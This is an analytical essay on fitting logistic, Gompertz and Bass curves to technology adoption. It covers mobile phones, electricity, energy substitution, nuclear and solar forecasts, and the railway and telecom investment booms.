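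Mobile phones spread much faster. Kelly's *A finger in the airwaves?* puts the number of users worldwide at about 55 million at the end of 1994, or one for every 100 people. Chu's *Model selection and driving forces for mobile telephony diffusion* (2010) reports that mobile subscriptions overtook fixed lines in 2002, by 1.2 billion to 1.1 billion. By 2008 there were 4.1 billion mobile subscriptions and 1.3 billion fixed lines. Growth has since nearly stopped. ITU's *The number of mobile broadband subscriptions is approaching the level of mobile-cellular* (2024) puts it at 1.1% a year over the previous five years. In 2025 there were 112 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people.

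Internet use is still rising. ITU (2026) estimates that 76% of the world's people are online, with 93% online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Within a single country, the spread can be quick. *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) found that internet addresses per person followed a logistic curve, and that the average country took about 16 years to go from 1% to 99% of its ceiling, compared with estimates of 60 years for electrification and 100 for steam power. That ceiling was roughly one address for every three-person household, so the curve describes connections rather than users. Worldwide, the share of people online was already about 1% in the mid-1990s, and 2 billion people are still offline thirty years later.

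### Curves fitted to mobile subscriptions

Researchers in many countries have fitted logistic, Gompertz and Bass curves to mobile subscriptions. *Diffusion models of mobile telephony in Greece* (Michalakelis, Varoutas and Sphicopoulos, 2008) and *Modelling and Forecasting Mobile Telecommunication Services* (Dergiades and Dasilas, 2009) both studied Greece over almost the same years. *The diffusion of mobile telecommunications services in Korea* (Lee and Cho, 2007) compared a logistic curve with a standard time-series model. *A new approach to the logistic function with some applications* (2014) used only the logistic curve for Germany.

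| Country and years | Preferred curve | Forecast, per 100 people | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 1994–2005 | Gompertz | Ceiling of 123 | 194 in late 2009, or a peak of 125 in 2008, depending on the count |
| Greece, 1993–2005 | Logistic | Under 0.5% growth a year to 2015 | Up by a third from 2005 to 2008 |
| South Korea, 1984–2002 | Logistic | Ceiling of 71 | Passed 100 in 2010 |
| Germany, 1995–2000 | Logistic | Ceiling of 133 | 130 in 2013 |

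The two Greek studies each used about a dozen yearly figures and reached different conclusions about which curve forecasts best. Michalakelis and colleagues held back the last one, two or three years of data and measured how well each curve predicted them. The Gompertz had the smallest error every time. With two years held back, its average error was 0.9%, compared with 6.4% for the logistic and 3.6% for the better of two Bass versions. Dergiades and Dasilas ran a similar test, and the logistic did best.

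Michalakelis and colleagues fitted their curves to the operators' own subscription totals, which were higher than the World Bank's. For 2004, the operators' total was 104 per 100 people, while the World Bank's was 85. This difference makes the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Greece* an imperfect check on the Gompertz ceiling, although the ceiling appears to match that series very well. The series peaks at 124.6 per 100 people in 2008, then stays between 107 and 121.

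The operators' totals kept climbing, to an estimated 194 per 100 people at the end of 2009, according to GSMA Intelligence's *Greek mobile market contracts by 12.5% in first half of 2010* (2010). A new law then required owners to register their prepaid cards, and operators began cutting off the unregistered ones. By mid-2010 the figure had fallen to 170. The ceiling was therefore badly wrong for the operators' totals, the series it came from, and it was partly luck that it was right for a different series.

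The German estimate uses the fact that a logistic curve's yearly growth increases fastest at 21.1% of its ceiling. In Germany this happened at 0.28 subscriptions per person, which implies a ceiling of 0.28/0.211, or 1.327 per person. The result is impressive, but the study appeared in 2014, when the value it was estimating was already known. For Slovakia, the same method gave a ceiling anywhere from 0.57 to 1.09 per person.

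Results from other places are mixed. *Diffusion of mobile telephony* reports that the logistic did best in Taiwan, while *Innovation Diffusion* reports that the Gompertz did best in China from 1986 to 2007. Chu notes that researchers have no established principle for choosing a growth model.

### Why the ceilings moved

Around 2000, some analysts expected European countries to level off at 80 to 90 subscriptions per 100 people. Dones and Pérez note in *The Diffusion Process of Mobile Telephony in Europe* that Austria had already reached that level in 2000, and that some people had one handset for work and another for personal use.

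Subscriptions per 100 people equal users per 100 people multiplied by subscriptions per user. Prepaid SIM cards made it easy to hold more than one subscription. A customer with no monthly bill can keep an extra card for cheaper calls on another network, or stop using a card that the operator may still count. GSMA Intelligence found an average of 2.1 cards per user in Greece. At that rate, 194 subscriptions per 100 people correspond to about 92 users, which is much more consistent with saturation. Connected devices now add subscriptions that don't belong to any person. The ITU estimates that 84% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone in 2026, so ownership is still below 100% even though total subscriptions have passed 100% of the population.

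The number of people who want a phone also depends on its price. Michalakelis and colleagues report that Greek mobile prices fell by about 54% in three or four years. Ceilings also differ widely between countries. *Impact of Information and Communication Technology on Individual Well-being* (2022) fitted Bass curves in South Asia and found ceilings ranging from 77 per 100 people in India to 192 in the Maldives, with a close fit in both.

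One remedy is to let the ceiling move. A Korean-language study of Mongolia, *몽골 이동통신 시장의 확산 패턴 연구*, found that the logistic did best of three standard curves, but that describing the country's continued growth required a ceiling that rises with investment in the network. This makes sense, since people can't subscribe where there is no signal. But a forecaster who uses such a curve has to predict investment first.

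Smartphones then started a new wave of adoption. Mobile broadband grew from less than half of all mobile subscriptions in 2015 to 89% in 2025. Total subscriptions hardly grew in the later part of that period, so by then mobile broadband was mostly replacing older subscriptions, a change that the total doesn't show.

*Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* (2021) fit curves with fixed and moving ceilings to worldwide smartphone sales. A Bass curve with a fixed ceiling fit reasonably well but implied that sales would soon level off, which the paper treated as a defect because its data showed no sign of saturation. Three versions with moving ceilings fit significantly better. But sales did stop growing, as the fixed-ceiling curve implied. Yearly smartphone shipments peaked in 2016 at nearly 1.5 billion and had not regained that level by 2025.

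### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

According to a popular story, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T around 1980 that the United States would have only 900,000 mobile subscribers by 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* repeats the story and gives the actual number as 109 million, about 121 times as many.

The source of the forecast is uncertain. Jagdish Sheth and Rajendra Sisodia, two business professors writing around 1994, credited it to AT&T's own Bell Labs. The newsletter *So What?* credits McKinsey but describes the forecast as worldwide. No original report has come to light, but the number may well be genuine, since it was in print by the mid-1990s.

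Either way, the forecast failed early. Commercial service began in October 1983. The country had a million subscribers less than four years later and more than 13 million after a decade, according to the trade newspaper RCR Wireless.

We can't tell which curve the forecasters had in mind from a single number for a single year. They probably expected a small market, though they might have expected a large one that grew very slowly. *So What?* attributes the forecast to bulky handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high costs. If none of these had improved, 900,000 subscribers, about 0.3% of Americans, would have been a reasonable guess at the ceiling. The forecasters therefore probably misjudged the ceiling rather than the shape of the curve. A logistic and a Gompertz would have failed equally badly with a ceiling anywhere near 900,000.

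Even a crude exponential would have done better once service had begun. Subscribers grew from 1 million to 13 million in about six years, or 53% a year. Seven more years at that rate would have given about 260 million subscribers in 2000, 2.4 times the actual number.

Forecasters kept underestimating growth after the market had taken off. The ITU collected predictions from the trade press of 1991 and 1992. One firm expected GSM, the new digital standard, to have 1.9 million European subscribers by 1995, but by the middle of that year it had more than 7 million. Three forecasts for all cellular subscribers in Europe in 2000 ranged from 11.5 million to 20 million. Greece alone, with 11 million people, had 5.9 million by then. Kelly notes that such errors were costly because companies used the forecasts to plan networks and order handsets.

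### The decline of the fixed line

Worldwide, fixed lines fell from 20 per 100 people in 2005 to 11 in 2023, according to ITU's *Broadband subscriptions continue to grow strongly* (2023). Logistic and Gompertz curves with a fixed ceiling can't fit that fall because they never decline. Neither can the Bass curve, in which yearly purchases decline after the peak but the total number of buyers never does.

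The curves don't account for a rival product. Michalakelis, Varoutas and Sphicopoulos (2010), in *Innovation diffusion with generation substitution effects*, observe that ordinary diffusion models usually leave out replacement by the next generation. Fisher and Pry's method includes it, so it's the natural one to try here. It assumes that the ratio of new to old grows at a constant rate. The ratio of mobile subscriptions to fixed lines rose from 1.1 in 2002 to 3.2 in 2008, or 19% a year. At that rate, the ratio would have reached about 45 by 2023, but it was only 10.

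The method predicted the direction of change correctly but got the speed badly wrong. Mobile operators were running out of new customers, while fixed lines shrank by only about 3% a year. The two products also weren't pure rivals, since fixed lines still grew by about 200 million between 2002 and 2008, while mobile subscriptions more than tripled. The connection into the home is now also used for broadband, which has reached 20 fixed subscriptions per 100 people, slightly above the peak for telephone lines.

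### Which curve fits best

An S-curve describes the rise of mobile subscriptions well in most single countries, but neither the logistic nor the Gompertz curve consistently fits better. The plateau can be quite stable. In the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in the Euro Area*, subscriptions stayed between 121 and 124 per 100 people from 2018 to 2022. Estimating the plateau beforehand is difficult, and the choice of what to count matters more than the choice of equation. The share of people who own a phone or use the internet is much safer to extrapolate than the number of subscriptions, because it can't pass 100%.

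The world total combines countries at very different stages of adoption. While subscriptions in the euro area were flat, those in the poorest countries rose from 75.0 per 100 people in 2020 to 83.9 in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Least Developed Countries*. Because late starters like these are still growing, the global curve should level off more slowly than a logistic curve.

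A rough test supports this, assuming a world ceiling (K) of 115 subscriptions per 100 people, slightly above the present level. If y is the number of subscriptions per 100 people, the ratio y/(K − y) should grow at a constant rate on a logistic curve, but it grew by 48% a year from 1994 to 2002 and 33% a year from 2002 to 2008. On a Gompertz curve, ln(K/y) should shrink at a constant rate, but it shrank by 11% a year in the first period and 16% in the second. Growth therefore slowed more than a logistic curve predicts and less than a Gompertz curve predicts.

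This evidence is weak because it rests on three data points and a ceiling chosen in hindsight, but it favors a curve between the two, such as the Bertalanffy–Richards, which also forecast best in the study by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues. That curve isn't enough for a record that runs from the first fixed lines to mobile broadband, which is best described by stacked S-curves in which each new generation can take users from the one before.

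## Energy: electricity, nuclear power, wind and solar

Electricity took about forty years to spread from 10% to 90% of American homes, roughly nine times as long as hybrid corn took in Iowa. Energy usually changes slowly because a new source needs power stations, pipes or wires as well as machines that can use it. This slow change gives forecasters long records to fit. Energy has produced some of the closest fits in the literature, along with several of the worst forecasts.

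### Electricity in homes and factories

The table gives approximate dates for the United States, since the official surveys were often several years apart.

| Series | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with electric service | 1908 | 1924 | 1948 |
| Factory machine power from electric motors | 1903 | 1918 | 1940 |

A logistic curve through the first two dates in each row would reach 90% in 1940 for homes and 1933 for factories. A Gompertz curve would reach it in 1949 and about 1942, much closer to the actual dates. But the Depression fell in the second half of both records, so it may explain most of the late slowdown that the Gompertz curve fits better.

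In 1930 about 85% of homes in towns and villages had electricity, compared with about 10% of farms, because utilities doubted that lines to scattered farms would be profitable. The federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money for those lines, and by 1950 more than three quarters of farms had service. The national curve for homes therefore combines one curve for towns and villages with another for farms, which came about 25 years later and needed a change of policy.

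Factories were slow to electrify for a different reason. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but had few other benefits.

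The big savings came from putting a separate motor on each machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This meant redesigning the factory, so owners of serviceable old buildings had good reason to wait. David found that the growth of motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. By then motors already supplied over half of factory power. A forecaster who judged electricity by its effect on productivity in 1910 would have badly underrated it.

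### The substitution model

In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979), Marchetti and Nakicenovic extended Fisher and Pry's method from pairs of products to whole energy systems. They treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for a single market.

When more than two energy sources compete, their shares can't all follow logistic curves and still add up to 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic therefore gave each source three phases: growth, saturation and decline. On Fisher and Pry's transformed scale, a source's share follows a rising straight line during growth and a falling one during decline. During saturation, its share is whatever remains after subtracting the others. If coal's line puts it at 25% and gas's line puts it at 20%, oil's share is 55%. Only one source saturates at a time, and it is always the oldest one not yet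 in decline.

On that scale, a source's share f becomes y = ln(f/(1 − f)), with slope y′ and curvature y″. Under their rule, saturation ends and the source's final decline begins when y″/y′ reaches its minimum. The next-oldest source then takes over the leftover share.

The researchers fitted curves to 60 data sets, producing 300 examples, and the fit was close in all of them. Worldwide, a new energy source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market. Wars and depressions moved market shares off the curves only briefly. In a holdout test, the researchers fitted curves only to data from 1900 to 1920. The curves stayed close to the actual shares for the next fifty years, although the one for gas ended up off by about 7 percentage points.

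Their forecasts contradicted most others of the time. They expected coal to disappear fairly quickly, and gas to overtake oil and dominate the next fifty years. They thought solar power and nuclear fusion would hardly matter over that period because new sources take so long to grow. Nuclear power had too short a record to fit a curve to, so they assumed a share of 6% in 2000, or 10% in a more optimistic version. They forecast that oil would virtually disappear as a primary energy source in West Germany by 2000, which led them to ask, "what will automobiles run on?"

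The next table shows the actual shares of the world's commercial energy, rounded. The 2024 figures are based on the Energy Institute's annual review. Hydropower and other renewables make up most of the rest.

| Source | 1980 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 45% | 39% | 34% |
| Coal | 27% | 25% | 28% |
| Gas | 19% | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | 3% | 6% | 5% |

A rough calculation shows the size of the errors. If a source takes a century to go from 1% to 50% of the market, the ratio of its share to the combined share of all other sources grows by about 4.7% a year. At that pace, coal would have fallen from about 28% in 1974 to 11% in 2000 and 4% in 2024, while gas would have risen from about 18% in 1974 to 42% in 2000. Oil still supplied around 40% of Germany's energy in 2000.

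The nuclear figure for 2000 was about right, but it came mostly from official building plans. The line through 2% in 1977 and 6% in 2000 gives about 17% for 2024, more than three times the actual share.

The forecast for solar power has held up surprisingly well. Solar generated around 2,800 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, or over 8% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). That is still less than 2% of all primary energy if you count only the energy in the electricity itself. (Counting the fuel that a power station would have burned instead makes the share two or three times as large.)

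### Why a close fit failed

Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy, criticized the model in *Energy at the Crossroads* (2003), pointing out that the regular pattern broke down soon after its discovery. Coal and oil kept much more of the market than the model predicted, and gas gained much less. Smil saw this as evidence that prices and government decisions can change the course of an energy system. The model leaves out these influences because it depends only on time.

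The oil shock of 1973 is the clearest case. Marchetti and Nakicenovic knew about it but expected it not to change the rates of substitution, since earlier price changes hadn't. But it made oil too expensive for many power stations, and many utilities switched to coal or nuclear power. China later built most of its electricity system on coal. World coal use reached a record in 2024, and China burned more than half of it.

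This also shows a problem with treating energy as one market. A driver can't put coal in a car, and few power companies now want to burn oil. Coal kept electricity, the fastest-growing part of the market, while other fuels replaced it in railways and home heating. Those losses looked like a steady decline, but coal's share stopped falling once it had little left to lose outside electricity.

The 300 good fits were also weaker evidence than they sound. Many of the examples overlapped, such as Germany with and without firewood, and only coal, oil and gas had risen worldwide. The model calculates the saturating source's share by subtracting the other shares from the total, so that source has no separate curve that could fail to fit. The researchers had also worked out their rules from a few of the same cases. Even the holdout test used rules devised by people who had seen the full record, though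 it was still a much better test than most forecasters attempt.

### Nuclear capacity

In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, forecast that the world's nuclear power capacity would reach between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts (GW) by 2000. Capacity was 88 GW in 1977, and the reactors then under construction or planned would have raised it to at least 430 GW by 1990. It was actually about 320 GW in 1990 and 350 GW in 2000, and it is still under 400 GW today.

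Forecasters kept expecting nuclear power to recover. DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) reports that the International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2010 World Energy Outlook implied 470 GW of nuclear capacity by the end of 2017. DW puts the actual figure at 353 GW, which excludes many of the reactors Japan had shut down but not scrapped.

A logistic curve with a ceiling of about 370 GW fits this record quite well, but that doesn't mean nuclear power had saturated its market. Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996. France passed 70% in the 1980s, so there was no technical reason for the rest of the world to stop where it did. The substitution model had predicted that nuclear power would spread slightly more slowly in France than in West Germany, but France's government committed to reactors in 1974, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023.

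Slower growth in electricity demand first hurt American nuclear power well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until 1973, and utilities ordered reactors as if that would continue. Growth then fell to between 2% and 3%, and they canceled many of the orders.

Orders didn't recover because of cost. Later American reactors took longer to build and cost several times as much as the early ones, partly because regulators kept adding safety requirements during construction. The two reactors completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were seven years late and cost about $35 billion, up from an original estimate of $14 billion. Most technologies get cheaper as companies build more of them, which keeps attracting new buyers, but American reactors got more expensive.

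Policy then accounted for the differences between countries. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, Italy and Germany abandoned nuclear power, and Japan closed all its reactors for a time. China's capacity grew from about 2 GW in 2000 to nearly 60 GW. Cost is the best single explanation for the world total, because governments that could build reactors cheaply mostly kept building them. The ceiling of 370 GW therefore resulted from prices and decisions, and it could still rise. A forecaster in 1977 could hardly have predicted it from the curve, because capacity was then less than a quarter of that level and growing fast.

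### Wind and solar in national records

*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) measured how fast countries had added wind and solar power by fitting logistic and Gompertz curves to records from the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95% of the world's electricity.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* counts a technology as having taken off in a country once it supplies 1% of the electricity there. It measures a maximum growth rate only if growth has passed the inflection point of the fitted curve, because before that point the fastest growth may still be to come.

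The maximum growth rate here is absolute, measured as the percentage of the country's total electricity supply added each year. It equals rK/4 on a logistic curve and cK/e on a Gompertz curve, where K is the ceiling and r and c are the curves' speed parameters. For example, a country on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 16% and a speed of 0.2 adds at most 0.8% of its total supply in a year. This is a sensible measure because both curves must roughly match past growth, whatever ceilings they imply.

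Wind or solar power had taken off in more than half of the countries, and most of these were past the inflection point, which surprised the researchers.

| | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Average maximum, share of supply added per year | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Fastest country | Ireland, 2.6% | Chile, 1.8% |
| Large countries rarely exceed | 1.5% | 1.1% |

At the average rate for wind, a country needs more than twelve years to add wind power equal to 10% of its electricity supply. Cherp and colleagues found that countries that started later did not reach higher maximum rates, even though they had expected cheaper equipment and other countries' experience to help latecomers. They suggest that whatever delayed wind and solar in those countries, such as weak institutions, also slowed their growth. In about a quarter of the scenarios for limiting global warming, solar power grew by more than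 3.3% of world electricity supply a year, three times the highest rate in a large country.

The solar results are now out of date. Solar generation grew by 600 TWh in 2025 to reach 2,800 TWh, over 8% of the world's electricity. Total supply was therefore below 35,000 TWh, so the increase in solar generation equaled at least 1.7% of it. That worldwide rate is almost as high as Chile's was, and well above the rate that large countries rarely exceeded.

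Many of the inflection points were evidently pauses. Germany installed about 8 GW of solar a year around 2011, then cut its subsidies, and installations fell below 2 GW a year. In 2025 it added 17 GW, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*, enough to generate roughly 3% of the country's electricity. Spain, which had a solar boom and bust in 2008, added a record 14 GW that year.

Pakistan does not fit the finding about latecomers well. It added around 10 GW of solar in 2025, and households and businesses installed nearly all of it on their own. In a sunny country, that could generate about a tenth as much electricity as the national grid supplies.

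Some of Cherp and colleagues' argument still holds. Even the record growth of 2025 was only about half of what the fastest scenarios required, and no country can keep adding midday solar power forever without storage. But they treated the fastest growth on record as a guide to what was feasible, and their curves could not account for solar panels continuing to get cheaper after they wrote.

### The solar forecasts of the International Energy Agency

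The IEA advises governments, mostly of rich countries, and many companies and governments use its numbers to plan. For about two decades, its main scenarios showed yearly solar installations staying flat or falling, while actual installations kept rising.

*Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news outlet Unearthed, covers the early examples in the table below. Breyer's *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?* (2015) and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) cover the later ones.

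| World Energy Outlook | Solar additions in its scenarios | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW in 2015 | About 50 GW in 2015 |
| 2010 | Under 10 GW a year, for a total of about 85 GW in 2017 | A total of 402 GW in 2017 |
| 2015 | About 34 GW a year on average | About 99 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 | Falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | More than 600 GW in 2025 |

When additions are constant, total capacity grows in a straight line, as an S-curve does for a while around its inflection point. Each new edition of the IEA's forecast started from a higher level and, in effect, assumed again that solar power had reached its inflection point that year.

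According to DW, the IEA replied that critics misunderstand the Outlook, which contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions" based on government policies. This is partly fair, because a scenario that holds policy roughly constant can't be wrong just because governments later do more, and China, Germany and others did much more.

One problem with the reply is that the agency also publishes five-year forecasts, which it does call forecasts, and they had the same shape. *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016) compared four years of them. The world had added a record 153 GW of renewable capacity in 2015, and the IEA expected annual additions to fall to 131 GW by 2018, but they were around 180 GW that year. The agency also published an "accelerated case" with 3,031 GW of total renewable capacity in 2021, which turned out almost exactly right. Its analysts could therefore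 describe the correct path but didn't think it was the most likely one.

The scenarios also don't make much sense even with constant policies. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey notes that the cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20–25% each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose the world had installed 100 GW a year for twenty years, starting from the roughly 500 GW it had in 2018. Total capacity would have grown fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and costs would have fallen by another 40–49%. It's hard to see why annual installations would stay flat while costs fell that much. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid could take.

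Bias against solar power can't fully explain the agency's low projections, though. Carbon Brief's *Guest Post* shows that Greenpeace's projections were also too low. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, report on every Outlook from 1993 to 2022 and find that the projections of total energy demand, a big quantity that changes slowly, were largely accurate. The agency was bad at forecasting solar power, which was small and growing exponentially.

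The IEA did start to catch up. In May 2021 it raised its forecast for wind and solar by 25% within six months, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021). But even its most ambitious scenario of 2022, in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, had solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040. The trade association SolarPower Europe counts 664 GW in 2025, fifteen years early. (The IEA itself first put that year's additions at 605 GW and now puts them at 634 GW.)

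### The fall of 2026

Solar additions are falling in 2026. The IEA expects 547 GW for the year, down 14% (Øvrebø, 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*). The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, though it was still forecasting 649 GW in August. Growth in the annual market had already slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe (pv magazine, 2026, *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025*).

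The main cause is a policy change in China, which installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. Since June of that year, new Chinese projects have had to compete for contracts instead of receiving a fixed price. Developers rushed to finish before the deadline and then slowed down, and BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to fall by 37% in 2026. This partly supports the IEA's consistent view that solar growth depended on policy.

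Solar power also shows signs of saturation. BloombergNEF says that several large markets now have so much of it that operators must switch panels off more often to protect the grid, and that the electricity sells for less when the sun is shining. Unlike a change in auction rules, these problems get worse as more panels are installed, unless batteries and new uses for midday power grow as well.

If additions peaked permanently in 2025, that year was also the inflection point for total capacity, which stood at about 2,800 GW. A logistic curve would then level off at about 5,600 GW and a Gompertz curve at about 7,600 GW. The IEA forecasts another 3,600 GW from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That would bring the total to 6,400 GW, about 800 GW above the logistic curve's limit.

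The new forecast is still nearly flat, with 632 GW of additions in 2030, almost exactly the 2025 level. Many similar forecasts proved too low, but this one is harder to dismiss because BloombergNEF's figure for 2030 is only slightly higher, at 658 GW, and a forecast by the IEA's critics is now at risk of proving too high. Lopez and colleagues expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, which would require additions to grow by more than 80% in the four years from 2026.

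## Investment records: railways, telecom networks and reactors

A fall in yearly construction, like the one in solar power in 2026, may be a pause, a return to an earlier, slower pace, or the end of building. British railways, American telecom networks and American nuclear reactors provide examples of all three.

### British railways

A British railway company needed an act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorized each year is a good record of how eager investors were. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that Parliament authorized 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and a record 4,538 in 1846. The figure fell to 1,354 in 1847 and to 8 in 1850.

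Spending came later because the lines took years to build.

| Year | Spending on railways, £ million | Share of GDP | Railway revenue, £ million | Revenue per mile, £ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 5.0 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 7.5 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 12.7 | 1,918 |
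| 1856 | 9.0 | 1.2% | 22.0 | 2,527 |

In 1847 railways took half of all investment in Britain, even though share prices had been falling for two years. The share index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) peaked at 1,984 in August 1845 and fell 66% to a low of 673 in April 1850. Spending held up longer because companies had sunk so much money into unfinished lines that completing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them.

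Railway use kept growing. Revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850 and doubled again by 1860, falling only in 1858. Freight revenue grew tenfold between 1843 and 1860, overtaking passenger revenue in 1852. If fares and freight rates fell over this period, traffic grew even faster than revenue.

Railway investors lost money because the network grew faster than its revenue. Many had hoped for profits of 10% a year, which a few lines had earned before the boom. But in 1850 the industry's revenue was £12.7 million, or 5.2% of the £246 million invested, so shareholders could not have earned 10% even if the trains had cost nothing to run. Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen this from reliable figures then available.

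Investors did have one reason for optimism, because railway spending had recovered from an earlier crash. It peaked at £11.0 million in 1839, fell 56% by 1843, and passed its old peak by 1845. The lines begun in that earlier boom became successful, so the cut in spending looked like a mistake. Going by that precedent, investors in 1850 would have expected new records within a few years, but spending stayed between £9 million and £13 million a year through 1860. Rapid building eventually resumed, and *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes a third boom that added about as much mileage as the one in the 1840s.

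### American telecom networks

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the telecom boom from 1997 and attribute it to changes in both technology and regulation. Congress had opened local telephone markets to competition the year before. The spending figures below, from Brogan (2017), in *Broadband Investment Continues Trending Down in 2016*, cover American telephone, mobile and cable companies. The traffic figures are worldwide estimates by the equipment maker Cisco, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Internet traffic*. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

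| Year | US spending, $ billion | World traffic, petabytes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.3 | 1.9 |
| 1997 | 65.3 | 5.4 |
| 1998 | 72.1 | 12 |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 28 |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 84 |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 197 |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 405 |
| 2003 | 57.0 | 784 |

Spending fell by 52% in three years, while traffic grew more than ninefold. Spending had peaked at about 1.2% of American GDP, so the boom was much smaller relative to the economy than the British one.

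During the boom, people in the industry often repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 12.5 each year. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Andrew Odlyzko links this claim to the telecom company WorldCom and its internet business, UUNet.

Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the internet*, found that traffic was doubling about once a year. It had grown at about the claimed rate, doubling every 100 days, for a short time in 1995 and 1996, and they traced one report of 1,000% yearly growth to data that ended in 1996. Over the four years from the end of 1996, yearly doubling would multiply traffic by 16, compared with about 25,000 for doubling every 100 days.

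A simple check would have exposed the error. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calculates that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of the world's 500 million users would then have accounted for about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day. Yet in late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and cited this as proof that the supply of fiber could not meet demand.

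Anyone who applied even the correct growth rate for internet traffic to the whole network would have overestimated demand. At the end of 1997, the internet used only about 10% of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Telephone calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year, and private data lines used the other 45% and were growing by 40%. Combined with the internet's growth, these rates imply that total demand grew about fourfold in four years. Over the same period, companies installed about five times as much fiber, and better equipment let each fiber carry about a hundred times as much data.

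Odlyzko's data on a link between Switzerland and the United States suggest that cheap capacity does not create its own demand, at least in the short run, though some builders may have hoped it would. The link's operators tripled its capacity at the end of 1998, and traffic rose briefly, then went back to nearly doubling each year.

Estimates of how much fiber lay unused vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) described a March 2001 report by the bank Merrill Lynch, which found that only 3% of available American capacity carried traffic. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that 95% of the cable was completely unused. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cited the research firm TeleGeography, which estimated that 10% of fibers carried any traffic and that companies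 had equipped only 10% of the channels on those fibers, so 1% of potential capacity was in use.

The consulting firm TeleChoice disputed the idea of a glut and concluded that a shortage was near. It studied 22 routes between major cities and found 22% of the fibers in use, or about 150 out of 690 on an average route, according to Channel Futures (2001). On 14 of those routes, demand had reached 70% of supply, the usual signal to put more fibers into service (Compound Semiconductor, *Debate rages over fiber glut*). But these were main routes, and companies cut their spending by another 35% in 2002, so TeleChoice's warning was a poor guide to investment.

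Not all of the unused fiber was waste, though. Digging is expensive, so a company that has opened a trench has good reason to lay spare fibers and buy the equipment for them later. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concludes that long-distance companies overexpanded by swapping and leasing each other's fiber but didn't build too much of it. Many of them had still borrowed against revenue that never came.

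The telecom companies WorldCom, Global Crossing and 360networks went bankrupt, as FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* notes in a comparison with the 1840s. The satellite telephone company Iridium had failed earlier, after investing about $6 billion. According to Caslon, private investors bought it out of bankruptcy for $25 million. Noam (2006) puts the telecom industry's accumulated debt at over $1 trillion worldwide and the loss in share values at $4 trillion.

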